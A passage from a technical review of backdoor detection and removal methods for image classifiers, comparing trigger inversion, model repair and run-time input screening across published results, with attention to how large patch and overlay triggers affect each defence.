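| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended overlay | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| WaNet warp | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| IAD, changing triggers | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
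| Clean-label attack | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| BppAttack, reduced colour depth | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

The results for warps and changing triggers are impressive. For the patch and the blended overlay, Neural Cleanse also identified the right class every time. Every network in this test had a backdoor, so the table doesn't show how often BTI-DBF would flag a clean network.

The figures for FeatureRE are far below the 93% and 95% that FeatureRE reports for WaNet and IAD. Detecting a backdoor is a different task from naming its target, but the two should be closely related because FeatureRE searches for each target class. Different settings or implementations probably also contribute to the gap.

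A large solid patch is particularly difficult for BTI-DBF because the second step penalises changes to the benign features, and a patch that hides much of the object is bound to change them. The step therefore penalises the generator for reproducing the planted patch. The generator can still succeed if some other change activates the same backdoor.

### BAN

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, found a flaw in the first step of BTI-DBF. (Their first author is a different Xu.) Nothing stops the mask from including almost every feature. The model then gives a wrong answer from the remaining features simply because so few are left.

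Their measurements for a 3×3 patch show this. The mask values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, and the loss on the remaining features was 2.17. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so 2.17 is close to the loss from guessing.

Xu and colleagues add a penalty of λ‖m‖₁, with λ set to 0.75, to keep the mask small. With this penalty, the mask's sum for the patch fell to 2,259 and the loss on the remaining features fell to 0.26. Those features still classified clean images well, so the mask had not isolated a distinct set of backdoor features. Under BppAttack, the loss with the penalty was 2.80, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the remaining features pushed the network toward wrong classes.

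They conclude that plain patches, like those in the BadNets attack, leave less prominent features than newer attacks do, so a method that looks for a large difference can miss them. The evidence is clearest for BppAttack. For WaNet and IAD, the losses were 2.34 and 2.25, which are hard to distinguish from the loss from guessing. The penalty is also sensitive to λ. In one example, raising λ from 0.7 to 0.8 reduced the sum of the mask values from 7,898 to 597.

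BAN combines the repaired mask with noise in the network's weights. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and searches for the δ and ξ that most increase the loss on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it limits the noise to 0.3. In a backdoored network, the noise disturbs the neurons that carry the backdoor and pushes many images towards the target class, whereas the errors in a clean network spread over many classes.

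The noise alone gave inconsistent results from one run to the next. BAN therefore runs clean images through the noisy network, keeps only the features outside the mask, and flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one class. One small backdoored network assigned 3,607 of 5,000 images to the target class, compared with 419 for a clean one. The test used 1% of the training set, or 500 images for CIFAR-10.

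BAN detects a backdoor without constructing a trigger image, so its detection step doesn't limit how many pixels a trigger may change. It is therefore the most likely of the four methods to be independent of pixel area.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on 60 CIFAR-10 networks for every attack, 20 each of ResNet18, VGG16 and DenseNet121. Each row of the table adds up the results for all 60. The table shows BTI-DBF in its repaired form.

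| Networks flagged, out of 60 | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | Repaired BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean networks (false alarms) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 3×3 patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Noise overlay, opacity 0.2 | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet warp | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| IAD, changing triggers | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

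The paper reports that BAN outperforms BTI-DBF by 9.99 percentage points on average. The gap in its main comparison is slightly larger, 97.2% against 86.4%, even with the repaired version of BTI-DBF. In a separate test on ResNet18, the original BTI-DBF flagged only 5 of 20 networks with a patch and none of the 20 with a noise overlay, while the repaired version flagged 18 and 20. The original's results contrast with the perfect scores that Xu, Huang and colleagues report for patches and overlays, but those scores measure whether the method could identify the target class.

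Most of the 10.8-point gap comes from warps, other hard-to-see triggers and false alarms. On the noise overlay, BAN and the repaired BTI-DBF tied, and Neural Cleanse beat both. The *BAN* conference slides also conclude that the older defences outperformed recent feature-space methods on attacks that add a pattern to the pixels.

The baseline results also depend heavily on tuning. With its default settings, UNICORN flagged every network, including the clean ones, so Xu and colleagues had to change its limits. They also had to loosen FeatureRE's limits because the defaults didn't work even on plain patches.

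BAN was 1.37 times as fast as BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 (56 seconds against 77) and 5.11 times as fast on a 200-class subset of ImageNet (about 19 minutes against 97). Xu and colleagues estimate that FeatureRE would need more than 400 hours for the same ImageNet task. The FeatureRE paper reports about two and a half hours on a 200-class subset with K-Arm's scheduling, which concentrates on promising classes, so these comparisons depend strongly on the implementation.

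### Results for larger patches and visible overlays

FeatureRE, UNICORN and BAN all have detection results for a 3×3 patch. The authors of FeatureRE and BAN did not vary the size of the patch. UNICORN's authors did, but measured how closely the activations caused by the recovered trigger matched those caused by the planted one, where 1 is a perfect match. They also varied the limit on the mask:

| Planted patch | Trigger area | Mask limit 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% (default) | 20% |
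|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.9% | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 9×9 | 7.9% | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that UNICORN is robust to larger patches. The match remained fairly good, but at the default limit it fell from 0.88 to 0.77 as the patch grew. Loosening the limit to 20% nearly eliminated this drop, but mostly because the match for the small patch got worse. UNICORN's performance therefore still depends somewhat on patch size, even though the method works partly in feature space.

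However, the mask limit doesn't directly limit the trigger's area. A 3×3 patch would fit within 1% of the pixels, but the match at a 1% limit was only 0.46. This may be because UNICORN measures the mask in a learned space, where the patch may take up a different share.

A match of 0.77 also doesn't measure how many backdoored networks the defender would catch. A trigger covering 7.9% of the image is well below the 19% that Neural Cleanse handled on traffic signs in its original evaluation. These experiments therefore don't show that feature-space methods can detect solid patches too large for Neural Cleanse.

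The evidence on visible overlays is a little broader but has its own problems:

- Photo filters recolour the whole picture visibly, and FeatureRE and UNICORN classified 93% and 97.5% of networks correctly. A filter hides nothing, though, and leaves every object recognisable.
- FeatureRE scored 95% against stripes that change each pixel by at most 20 of the 255 brightness levels.
- BTI-DBF named the target class every time for a blended overlay, but so did Neural Cleanse.
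- BAN flagged 55 of 60 networks with a noise overlay at an opacity of 0.2. Chen and colleagues found noise at that opacity hard to notice, so this is a weak test of visible triggers.

Xu, Liu and colleagues also describe an attack designed to evade feature-based defences, which overlays a Hello Kitty picture at an opacity of 0.2. They report that BAN withstood the attack, but they label the trigger a patch in their results table, so it isn't clear whether the result is for the overlay or for a patch. Neural Cleanse flagged 18 of the 20 networks in that test.

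Much of the remaining evidence comes from tests on warps, reduced colour depth and similar triggers. These tests show that a method can handle a trigger that changes nearly every pixel, but not that it can handle a solid patch that hides part of the object.

Large patches might be easier to recover, though the evidence is indirect. For the 3×3 patch, Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the loss on the features outside the mask rose from 0.17 with 1% of the data poisoned to 2.06 with 10%. The backdoor features seem to stand out more when the network has learned the trigger more strongly, and a larger patch might have the same effect. But the networks also became less accurate on clean images at higher poisoning rates, which would raise the loss anyway.

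### Limits on pixel change

FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF all require the altered picture to stay close to the original. This makes sense if the attacker wants to hide the trigger, but it makes the methods depend on pixels again.

A trigger can be compared with FeatureRE's limit by calculating the mean squared difference it makes to the rescaled image. On CIFAR-10, the rescaling divides each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.2. If a solid patch differs from the picture by 100 of the 255 brightness levels, each covered pixel contributes (100/255/0.2)², or about 3.8, to the squared difference. Multiplying 3.8 by the share of the image that the patch covers gives the mean.

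| Trigger | Mean squared difference | Within the limit of 0.15? |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 0.03 | yes |
| Stripes, up to 20 brightness levels | 0.08 | yes |
| 6×6 patch | 0.13 | yes |
| Full-image overlay, opacity 0.2 | 0.15 | borderline |
| 7×7 patch | 0.18 | no |
| 9×9 patch | 0.30 | no |
| 16×16 patch | 0.95 | no |

With this contrast, FeatureRE's search could reproduce a 6×6 patch but would incur a penalty for a 7×7 one. This limit is far tighter than the cut-off Neural Cleanse showed in its own experiments. Halving the contrast would allow a patch with four times the area.

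UNICORN's SSIM limit has a similar effect. If SSIM were 0 wherever a patch covers the image and 1 everywhere else, a patch over 25% of the image would average 0.75, below the required 0.85.

These limits apply to the trigger that the search recovers, which may be only a small piece or a faint imitation of the planted one. But if the network responds only when most of a 16×16 patch is present, the search must exceed the limit or fail. FeatureRE penalizes triggers that exceed the limit but doesn't rule them out.

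A defender who suspects a large trigger could loosen the limit. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.35, enough for a 9×9 patch in the example above, increased FeatureRE's false alarms from 1 to 3 among 20 clean networks. The test used IAD triggers, so the benefit for large patches is unknown. A 16×16 patch would need a limit close to 1, which might allow the search to turn one object into another in a clean network.

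### When the trigger isn't distinct in feature space

FeatureRE's 5% limit and UNICORN's 10% limit on the marked activations are also assumptions about size. They fit the warning from Reese and colleagues that inversion needs a trigger that is consistent and small in feature space. With a 3% limit, FeatureRE missed 3 of 20 backdoored networks instead of 1, and with a 10% limit it raised 2 false alarms instead of 1. Accuracy changed little over this range, but this test again used IAD's triggers.

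A trigger can be hard to recover because of its size, and also because it resembles features that the network uses for ordinary classification. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) examines attacks that hide the trigger among the features of the source class (the class of the original image). An imprecise search may then recover those features instead of the trigger. The paper argues that more precise recovery improves both detection and repair, and reports detection accuracies of 96–99% for its method on six combinations of dataset and attack.

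This problem could affect large everyday objects. In tests by Wenger and colleagues, activation-based sorting failed against sunglasses and bandanas. Both already appear in ordinary photographs of faces, so a pair of sunglasses may be harder to isolate than a white square of the same area.

*InverTune* (2025) extends trigger inversion to CLIP. It searches directly in the space where CLIP represents both pictures and text, and usually converges within a few hundred steps. The paper claims the method can recover triggers that are spread across the image or that change all of it. It still describes the trigger as a mask and a pattern, however. These can represent a fixed overlay exactly but can only approximate a warp that moves each picture's own pixels.

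*REFINE* (2025) reprograms the model instead of using trigger inversion. It argues that defences that clean input images by recovering and removing the trigger are intrinsically limited.

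## Removing the backdoor from a trained model

A defender who finds a backdoor can discard the model, but training a new one may cost too much or require data the defender doesn't have. The defender can instead repair the backdoored model. Some repairs recover a trigger and train the model to ignore it. Others change the model's neurons or weights without recovering a trigger.

### Unlearning a recovered trigger

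Unlearning reverses the poisoning. The defender stamps a recovered trigger on clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the network (continues its training for a short time) on a mix of stamped and unstamped images. The stamped images weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, and the unstamped ones preserve accuracy on clean images.

Using a recovered trigger to remove the backdoor works well when that trigger resembles the planted one. But trigger inversion looks for the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, so it may return only part of a large trigger.

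Suppose the target class needs 8 extra points to overtake the true class, and each quarter of a 16×16 patch adds 5. Any two quarters are enough, so the search returns only two. Fine-tuning then trains the network to ignore those two. If the other two still add 5 points each, the full patch adds 10 points and the attack works as before. A defender who can test only the recovered piece would see its ASR fall to almost zero and wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

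In a real network, however, the same neurons may respond to all four quarters, so unlearning one would also weaken the others. The defender can also repeat the search after fine-tuning, which in this example would find the remaining quarters.

The retest of Neural Cleanse in *TABOR* showed that a defense can recover only part of a trigger, but it is less clear how often this spoils a repair. Unlearning worked poorly against Veldanda and Garg's sunglasses trigger, but also against their much smaller lipstick trigger.

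### Sampling many triggers

Even a tiny trigger can be hard to unlearn from a single recovered example. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a backdoor with a 3×3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 network, then searched for the trigger repeatedly from different random starting points. The recovered patterns varied widely, and many had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the original trigger. The network had generalised from the original to a range of other triggers, so a single recovered pattern could be far from the original.

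Their method trains a small generator network to turn random numbers into triggers. Training minimises

max(0, β − p) − α · H

Here p is the average probability that the backdoored network gives the target class when a generated trigger is present. H estimates the entropy of the triggers, a measure of how varied they are, and α sets the weight given to variety. The first term becomes zero once p reaches β, and the generator can then improve its score only by producing more varied triggers. During fine-tuning, the defender stamps images with new triggers from the generator.

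A black-and-white 3×3 patch has 2⁹, or 512, possible patterns. Qiao and colleagues left out rotations, reflections and colour inversions of other patterns and tested the remaining 51. With β = 0.9, the repair reduced the average ASR from 98.7% to 3.4%, and the highest ASR afterwards was 5.9%. Unlearning with the planted trigger itself left an average ASR of 2.4%, so there was little room for improvement.

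When the backdoor was removed using a single recovered trigger, the result depended heavily on chance, and the worst run left an attack success rate of more than 51%. One network with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the inverted checkerboard, and no single pattern can represent both.

Qiao and colleagues tested their defence on 51 triggers, each covering 0.9% of the image. The defender knew the trigger size and used 8,000 clean images. Covering the range of working triggers could be much harder for larger patches, since a 16×16 colour patch has 768 values and a 3×3 patch has 27. For large triggers, they suggest a different generator with an extra output for opacity, but leave it to future work.

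### Unlearning in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send their updated weights to a central server, which combines them. A malicious client can plant a backdoor through its updates, and the server never receives the poisoned images. In *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), each honest client recovers triggers from the current shared model and unlearns them on its own data. When the server combines the weights, this unlearning counteracts the poisoning.

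In the main experiments on FLIP, 10 of 100 clients took part in each round, and 4 of the 10 were malicious. With attackers in every round, FLIP reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 1.9% on handwritten digits and from 84.7% to 22.9% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.8% to 71.3%. These results depend partly on a run-time rule that rejects images when the model's confidence is low, so they don't measure unlearning alone.

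Zhang and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that all the existing defences they tried failed under this attack. Krum, which selects client updates that lie close to the others, left an ASR of only 0.1% on the digits, with higher clean accuracy than FLIP. On CIFAR-10 it left an ASR of 18.8%, although its clean accuracy was just 40.3%.

They also tested triggers of different sizes and report a significant reduction in attack success rate (ASR) with comparable clean accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the theoretical guarantee is limited. They prove that unlearning cannot lower the loss on triggered images if the recovered trigger is within a certain bound of the planted one at every pixel, and the proof covers only a one-layer model with one honest and one malicious client.

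A recovered trigger that misses part of a large patch can easily exceed a bound on the error at any single pixel. If the patch changes each pixel by 100 brightness levels and the recovered trigger leaves out one corner, the error in that corner is the full 100 levels, however closely the rest matches.

### Pruning and fine-tuning without a trigger

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since these may serve only the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. It could be less effective when the trigger is an everyday object such as sunglasses, because a neuron that detects sunglasses is also active on clean photographs of people wearing them.

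Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) also removes neurons, but chooses them by their sensitivity. The defender searches for small changes to the neurons that most damage the network's predictions on clean images, then removes the neurons most sensitive to these changes. BAN uses similar changes to detect backdoors.

Neural attention distillation (NAD) changes the network's attention maps, which record where in the image a layer's activations are strong. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored network to match the attention maps of a "teacher" network trained on clean images. If the teacher's attention covers the whole face and the backdoored network's attention is on the sunglasses, matching the teacher should shift attention away from the trigger.

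Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM) adjusts all the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning looks for weights θ with a low loss L(θ) on clean images, but a backdoored network already has a low loss on them, so its weights may barely move. FT-SAM instead minimises

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

This is the highest loss that a small change ε to the weights can cause, where ρ limits the size of the change. Training has to find weights that still work when changed slightly, which can move the network further from its backdoored state.

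None of these methods includes a limit on trigger area. Size can still matter indirectly, because it can affect how many neurons the trigger activates and how much those neurons also contribute to classifying clean images.

### Reconstructing the shift that a trigger causes

In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) estimate how the trigger changes the network's activations without reconstructing the trigger. A neuron's trigger-activated change is its activation on a triggered image minus its activation on the clean version, averaged over many images. They focus on the latent representation, the list of activations just before the last layer. A defender who knew the changes there could add them to a clean image's latent representation to predict roughly how the network would classify the triggered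 image.

Calculating the change directly requires the trigger. The defender therefore looks for the smallest shift that would send every clean image to a given class. Let x̂ᵢ be the latent activations of image i, and let wⱼ be the last layer's weights for class j. For each class k, the defender finds the shift s that minimises ½‖s‖², subject to

(wₖ − wⱼ) · (x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

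The condition requires class k to score at least as high as every other class on every image, ignoring the constant offsets that the last layer adds. With 2,500 images and ten classes, this gives 22,500 inequalities. But s is the same for all images, so for each other class only the image where class k has the largest deficit matters, which leaves nine inequalities.

Suppose there is one rival class, the largest deficit is 8 points, and wₖ − wⱼ is (2, 1). The smallest shift that closes the deficit is (3.2, 1.6), because 2 × 3.2 + 1 × 1.6 = 8. Its length is about 3.6. With several rivals, the smallest shift is a weighted sum of the differences wₖ − wⱼ. A standard solver can find it reliably, whereas the search in Neural Cleanse can get stuck on a poor solution.

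The defender then compares the lengths of the shifts. Backdoor training brings the target class's boundary closer to the other classes, so its shift should be unusually short. On CIFAR-10, Iwahana and colleagues flag a class if the length of its shift is more than two standard deviations below the mean. Across six attacks, the target class's shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the mean. No shift in a clean network was more than 1.48 standard deviations below the mean.

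That margin is narrower than it may seem, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation, and with ten classes no score can fall below −3. The cut-off also depends on the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, where a clean class scored −2.45, the cut-off was −3.5.

For the repair, the defender fine-tunes the network to minimise the average of

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · ℓ(g(x̂ + s), y)

Here f(x) is the network's output for a clean image, y is its true label, g is the last layer, s is the shift for the target class, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second trains the network to give the correct label even after the shift, so this is a form of unlearning that shifts the image's features instead of stamping a trigger on the image.

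Iwahana and colleagues used 5% of the training set as clean data and compared their method with eight others. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after repair for ResNet18 networks trained on data that was 10% poisoned. The patch trigger is a picture of a sunflower, and the overlay trigger is Hello Kitty at an opacity of 0.2. Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) fine-tunes the network on images altered to mislead it.

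| Repair | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Overlay, CIFAR-10 | Patch, traffic signs | Overlay, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 100% | 14.0% | 100% | 97.8% |
| ANP | 2.7% | 91.1% | 100% | 96.9% |
| FT-SAM | 2.8% | 4.5% | 100% | 60.8% |
| SAU | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Latent shift | 10.9% | 1.7% | 6.8% | 7.1% |

The latent-shift method is more consistent than pruning or FT-SAM, but SAU left a lower ASR in all four cases. The latent shift reduced clean accuracy less than SAU did. Averaged over six attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2% with the latent shift and to 90.0% with SAU. On the larger ResNet50, the latent shift had the lowest average ASR, at 1.7%, but FT-SAM kept slightly more clean accuracy (90.3% against 89.4%). This contradicts Iwahana and colleagues' claim that their method beats all the others on both measures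 with that model.

In one side experiment on traffic signs, pruning neurons chosen using the estimated shift reduced the patch's ASR to 0.3%, but ordinary fine-tuning on clean images then raised it to 98.8%. This is a concern for anyone who prunes a network, because a defender who tested the model only before fine-tuning would have approved it, and the final model would have had a working backdoor.

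These results don't show how the repair depends on trigger size. The method doesn't limit the number of pixels a trigger may change, which is promising for large patches. But Iwahana and colleagues justify using the smallest shift by assuming that the attacker makes the trigger as inconspicuous as possible, so that it changes the activations only slightly. A large visible patch may shift the activations much further. If it shifts them by (6.4, 3.2) and the network has been trained to resist only (3.2, 1.6), the attack may still succeed. A patch that hides the object also removes information about the true class, and adding the same shift to every clean image doesn't reproduce that loss.

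### Steering images away from the target class

Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, also work with activations, and they tested their repair on sunglasses, tattoos and face masks. For each class, the defender averages the activations of clean images to get a typical point, called a prototype. If P_c is the prototype of class c and P_t that of the target class, the direction that a trigger should push images of class c is roughly

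V = P_t − P_c

The defender fine-tunes the network with the usual classification loss plus λ times a penalty. The penalty is the cosine of the angle between V and the direction in which an image's distance from its own prototype grows fastest. It is positive when the image leans towards the target class.

For example, P_c could be at (0, 0), P_t at (10, 0) and an image of class c at (3, 4). The image is then 5 units from its prototype, with a component of 3 units towards the target, so the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. If fine-tuning moves the image to (0, 5), the cosine falls to 0. Training the network to resist movement towards the target on clean images is meant to make it resist that movement when the trigger is present too.

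The basic method needs a small clean dataset and the target class, which Amula and colleagues infer with Neural Cleanse. They consider this inference reliable, but the earlier results for large triggers make that doubtful. A variant avoids the problem by treating each class in turn as the target. It is safer when the trigger may be large, but it needs more training when there are many classes.

The face experiments used photographs of ten celebrities for each trigger. The sunglasses were real, while the tattoo and masks came from Snapchat filters. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), followed by clean accuracy in brackets.

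| Repair | Sunglasses | Tattoo | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% (93.3%) | 72.1% (78.4%) | 99.7% (69.2%) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.5% (98.3%) | 31.9% (92.3%) | 21.1% (73.1%) |
| NAD | 40.4% (70.4%) | 18.5% (84.6%) | 0.0% (28.1%) |
| FT-SAM | 26.0% (89.4%) | 9.2% (92.3%) | 48.2% (75.9%) |
| Prototype-guided | 5.0% (71.7%) | 2.4% (86.5%) | 3.3% (63.5%) |

The prototype-guided repair was the only one of these methods to reduce the ASR to 5% or less for all three triggers. For sunglasses, though, it lowered clean accuracy by almost 22 percentage points, a large drop for a system that has to tell just ten people apart. The variant that doesn't need the target class reduced the ASR for sunglasses to 1.7%, but clean accuracy fell further, to 63.3%.

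The starting models were also weak. Before any repair, the tattoo network recognised only 78.4% of clean faces, and every repair in the table raised that figure. Better-trained networks might respond differently to repair.

After repair, masks left a slightly lower ASR than sunglasses despite covering more of the face, so the ASR doesn't rise with the area covered. However, the three triggers also differ in shape, position and realism, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. A low ASR also doesn't mean that the network recognises the person behind the mask, because it may predict a wrong identity other than the attacker's target.

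Amula and colleagues' results for FT-SAM differ sharply from those of Iwahana and colleagues. When the trigger was a patch on traffic signs, the attack success rate after FT-SAM was 1.7% in one study and 100% in the other. Amula and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data and Iwahana and colleagues 10%, and the studies also used different networks and training settings. A repair that succeeds in one published test may therefore fail completely on a different model.

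### Other inputs can still activate the backdoor

All these results measure whether the original trigger still works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested whether other inputs could still produce the target class after a repair. On CIFAR-10, BAN's repair step, which fine-tunes the network while adding noise to its neurons, reduced the attack success rate of the original triggers to 8–21%, but other altered inputs still succeeded 74–87% of the time. After NAD, the rates were 7–10% for the original triggers and 63–85% for the other inputs.

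Unlearning gave a similar result even when the defender knew the original trigger exactly. The trigger's attack success rate fell close to chance for most attacks, but the other inputs often remained highly effective. The paper concludes that the repairs break the link between one trigger and the target class but leave the underlying weakness in feature space.

The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. Each image was altered differently, and such image-specific changes can also fool networks without a backdoor. The main results don't include the success rate of the same procedure on a clean network, so they don't show how much of the 63–87% comes from the backdoor. The networks were also less accurate than usual, with a clean accuracy of about 79% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

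The inverted checkerboard is less open to this objection because it was a single pattern that worked across images. A repaired network will probably respond to patterns that nobody tested. A low ASR for the original trigger is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a successful repair.

### An acceptance check

A defender who has only a recovered trigger can't fully test a repair, but they can plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a model of the same design, repair that model with the same settings, and test the result. The tests should come after the last repair step, since later fine-tuning can restore a backdoor.

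1. Measure the ASR of the original trigger on images from other classes, in every position where an attacker might place it. The sample should be large, because even zero successes in 100 images is compatible with a true ASR of about 3%. Also count how many triggered images now receive their true class.
2. Repeat the test with the same trigger at other sizes and opacities. For a 7×7 patch, the defender could add 3×3 and 16×16 versions and try each at opacities of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. A network trained on faint copies can respond to solid ones, so testing only the version in the training data may miss a working attack.
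3. Measure clean accuracy before and after the repair, for each class as well as overall. A repair that pushes images away from the target class may also make the network reject genuine members of that class, and with many classes the average would hide this.
4. Put a clean model of the same design through the same repair and run all the tests on it. This shows how much accuracy the repair costs when there is no backdoor to remove. It also gives a baseline for large triggers, which can cause errors simply by hiding the object. If a 16×16 patch sends 15% of images to the target class in the repaired model and 14% in the repaired clean model, almost all of those errors have nothing to do with the backdoor. If the clean model's figure is 2%, the repair has probably left part of the backdoor in place.

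## Screening and repairing inputs at run time

When a classifier can't be fully repaired, the defender can still check each image as it arrives. The defender can reject a suspicious image, or try to remove the trigger and classify what remains.

### Blending the image with others

A trigger that works on almost any picture should also keep working when the defender lays another picture over it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, use this to detect triggered images:

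1. Blend the incoming image with each of N randomly chosen clean images. The main experiments used N = 100, though 10 were enough on traffic signs.
2. Run each blend through the network and compute the entropy of its class probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.
3. Average the N entropies and flag the image if the average falls below a threshold.

Blending a clean image of a dog with an image of a ship usually splits the network's prediction between the two classes. If it gives each class 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. If the dog image contains a trigger that still works after blending, the network might give the target class 99%, and the entropy drops to about 0.08 bits.

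The average measures how confident the network is on each blend, not whether its predictions agree. A network that confidently predicted a different class for every blend would also have a low average, so the method relies on the network being unsure about blends made from clean inputs.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27, rejects the roughly 1% of clean images with entropy below it.

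At a 1% false-alarm rate, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each test on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a 3×3 square, which contradicts the paper's statement that misses were always below 1% at this rate.

The method depends on whether the trigger still works after blending, not on the trigger's area. If both images are weighted equally, a solid patch keeps half its opacity whether it measures 3×3 or 16×16 pixels, and an overlay with an opacity of 0.3 drops to 0.15.

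Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that covered the whole image, a Hello Kitty picture overlaid at an opacity of 0.3. The highest entropy of any triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest of any clean image was 0.0035, so a threshold between the two separated all the triggered images from the clean ones. The gap was much narrower than for a small solid trigger, where the values were 0.000000008 and 0.029.

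*Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (Do, Harikumar and colleagues, 2022) found that STRIP worked well against large patches but poorly against high-opacity noise overlays. If an image with a 70% noise overlay is blended equally with a clean picture, the result is 50% clean picture, 35% noise and 15% original image. The paper suggests that the network treats this blend as the clean picture with some noise added, so the trigger no longer determines the answer. The noise presumably also makes the network less confident, because a confident answer would have low entropy and STRIP would still flag the input.

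STRIP also has trouble with triggers that work only on some classes. When the trigger worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP appears ineffective unless the defender already has triggered examples. This gap is serious because an attacker who uses a visible object has good reason to limit it to certain classes.

### Cutting out the influential region

Februus tries to repair the image. It uses GradCAM to draw a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the network's answer, removes the hottest region, and fills the gap using a generative network. This requires access to the model's internals.

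Februus, unlike STRIP, is directly affected by the trigger's area. It has to remove a large patch almost completely, which leaves its generative network less of the original picture to work from. An overlay, which is a picture blended over the whole image, has no separate region to remove. In tests by Do and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 12.6% for patches, but only to 92.7% for overlays.

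Februus can also damage clean images, where the region that matters most to the classifier is usually the object itself. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) ran Februus on a face-recognition network with small icons as triggers. The network then classified 89.5% of the triggered faces correctly but only 65.5% of the clean ones, down from 95.5% without the defence. The heat map highlights the icon on a triggered face, but on a clean face it may highlight the features that identify the person.

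The defender can limit the loss of clean accuracy by raising the heat-map threshold so that Februus removes less of each image. For a coloured one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 increased clean accuracy from 74.7% to 90.8%, but it also increased the ASR from 0.9% to 29.5%. Sun and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

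### Filtering every image

A defender can also pass every image through a filter network before classifying it. The filter has to remove the trigger but keep enough detail for the classifier to recognise the object. Do and colleagues propose two ways to train it.

Variational input filtering relies on compression. An encoder turns the image x into a short code z, and a decoder turns the code back into a filtered image x°. Training minimises

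−log p(y | x°) + λ₁‖x° − x‖ + λ₂ · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is small when the classifier gives the filtered image its true label y, and the second is small when the filtered image resembles the original. In the third term, the KL divergence measures how far q(z | x), the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for the image, is from p(z), a fixed normal distribution. If the two distributions were identical for every image, the code would carry no information about the image, so a higher λ₂ makes the encoder discard more detail. The defender hopes this will include the trigger.

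Adversarial input filtering trains a filter against a second network, the generator, which produces masks and patterns that might act as triggers for randomly chosen classes. The generator learns to make triggers that the filter fails to remove, and the filter learns to restore the clean images. The filter therefore learns to remove whatever acts like a trigger and can keep more of the image's other detail.

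Either filter reduces accuracy on clean images, because it changes them too. To avoid this, the defender can classify each image before and after filtering, then keep the answer if the two match and reject the image if they differ. Do and colleagues call this filtering then contrasting.

### Tests with wider patches and stronger overlays

Do and colleagues tested both filters on CIFAR-10 networks with increasingly large triggers. The first table shows results for patches, and we treat the reported trigger size as the side of a square in pixels. "Triggered accuracy lost" is the clean accuracy before filtering minus the accuracy on filtered triggered images. The last two columns apply to the comparison rule. The three before them apply to a defender who filters every image and always uses the prediction on the filtered version.

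| Patch (area) | Filter | Clean accuracy lost (points) | ASR | Triggered accuracy lost (points) | Clean images rejected | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 (2.4%) | Variational | 7.7 | 2.5% | 11.3 | 11.0% | 2.6% |
| 5×5 (2.4%) | Adversarial | 5.6 | 2.4% | 9.0 | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| 11×11 (11.8%) | Variational | 11.1 | 3.9% | 31.1 | 14.4% | 3.9% |
| 11×11 (11.8%) | Adversarial | 5.5 | 3.3% | 24.0 | 9.0% | 3.2% |
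| 17×17 (28.2%) | Variational | 9.1 | 5.4% | 55.6 | 12.8% | 4.9% |
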